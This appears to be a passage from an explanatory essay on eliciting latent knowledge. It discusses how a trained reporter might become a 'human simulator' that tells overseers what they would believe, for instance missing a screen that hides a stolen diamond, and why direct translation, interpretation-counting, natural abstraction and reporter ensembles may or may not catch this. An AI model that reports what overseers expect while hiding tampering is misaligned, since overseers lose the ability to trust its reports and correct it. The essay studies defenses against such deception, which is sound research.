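That assumption fails if the predictor represents the world in more than one way. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem of translation with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step.

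In their example, the people in this world can't see individual cells. They see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and infer objects from how the numbers change. One type of object has a count of 5 and moves diagonally. A predictor that simulates every cell represents this object, a glider, as a moving pattern of five live cells.

A direct translator looks for that pattern. It needs the full pattern for every type of object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and the description of those rules grows more slowly. When objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler, so a preference for simple reporters would select it.

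A more advanced predictor might stop simulating cells in some regions and instead track each glider's position and direction. An alignment map for the cells would then have no five-cell pattern to read in those regions. Suppose the predictor uses cells for 90% of inputs and gliders for the rest. It will use cells for both inputs in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of swaps, so a map that works only for cells can still score at least 81%.

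We should be able to find the two groups by sorting the inputs according to which swaps succeed, as Li and colleagues did with language models. We could then train a map for each group, but only if people can label inputs in both. The predictor might use its new method mainly for complicated plans, where there are no labels.

Some contestants hoped to avoid this by training a reporter for a simple predictor, where direct translation is easy, and updating it as the predictor improves. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the predictor starts to average in forecasts from a second method. That method may have little weight at first, but an honest reporter needs a whole new translation for it. If that translation is complicated enough, it is easier to add a human simulator for the new method alone, which would make the reporter honest about some plans and not others.

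### Interpretations that make the answers true

So far the candidates have been variables we can describe in words. A further difficulty, from logic, is that there may be a great many interpretations of the predictor's internals under which people's answers are true. When we train a reporter on those answers, we are looking for one such interpretation.

Suppose a reporter reads ten activations, each either 0 or 1. The activations have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible joint states, and any rule that assigns "diamond" or "no diamond" to each state is a possible interpretation. If people correctly label 1,000 different states, 24 remain unlabeled, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, fit every training label.

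A preference for simple rules removes most of these, but A is also simple. Making people's answers richer doesn't necessarily help. We might add the sentence "if the camera is clear, the video shows whether the diamond is there", but the reporter can reinterpret "clear" along with "diamond". The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties, has an interpretation that makes them all true. In principle, a reporter could predict what people will say, construct an interpretation that makes it true, and then translate faithfully under that interpretation.

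Christiano and colleagues have the same worry about interpretability research. If "diamond" is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, a reporter can easily invent the structure that researchers hope to find. Swaps rule out interpretations that fit only the labels, because the reporter can't change what the predicted video means, but they don't rule out a map designed to produce the right videos.

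One possible remedy is to ask why the reporter's answers fit together. If the predictor has one neuron for "diamond here at minute 10" and another for "diamond here at minute 11", a strong connection between them explains why a direct translator's answers agree, whereas a human simulator's answers agree because it searches for a consistent story. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about this approach in 2021, but had no precise definition of a reason. The Alignment Research Center later pursued the idea by looking for the reasons behind correlations in a model's output, using gliders in the Game of Life as a simple example. In the vault, two successive frames may both show a diamond either because the diamond stayed where it was or because a screen kept displaying one. A method that could tell these reasons apart would be useful even without a variable named "diamond".

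### Natural abstraction as a selection rule

Wentworth proposes choosing among interpretations by how natural they are. He suspects that the things people have concepts for are summaries of information that is relevant in many places at once. Given a large set of variables X₁ to Xₙ, such as the frames of a video, we look for a summary F(X) such that most of the variables are approximately independent once we know F.

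For example, there may be a 1/2 chance that the diamond has a scratch. If we see the scratch in frame 1, we can predict it in frame 200, so the frames aren't independent. Once we know whether the diamond is scratched, frame 1 doesn't help us predict the scratch in any other frame. The scratch therefore belongs in the summary, along with the diamond's shape and the room's lighting.

This method could also reveal a screen. Suppose the screen goes up at frame 100 and shows a stock picture of a diamond. A scratch in frame 1 then gives no information about frame 200, so the predictor must be treating the later diamond as a different object. But if the screen plays an old recording of the real diamond, the scratch appears in both frames and the method identifies only one object.

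A rule like this would probably exclude an arbitrary table of states, since it summarises nothing that recurs. The rule gives less reason to prefer D to A, because the appearance of a scene is also relevant to many frames. It is also hard to apply in practice, because the calculation in Wentworth's outline returns one summary that mixes the diamond, the walls and the lighting, with no worked-out way to separate them.

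If several candidates survive, we don't have to choose one. Christiano and colleagues propose training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. They expect a reporter that does well in training but fails later to err mostly by reporting what people would believe, so an alarm deserves more weight than a reassurance. This argument fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others. It also needs at least one reporter that tracks the diamond. If every candidate stands for "none of the listed things happened", they will all report that the diamond is safe when something not on the list removes it.
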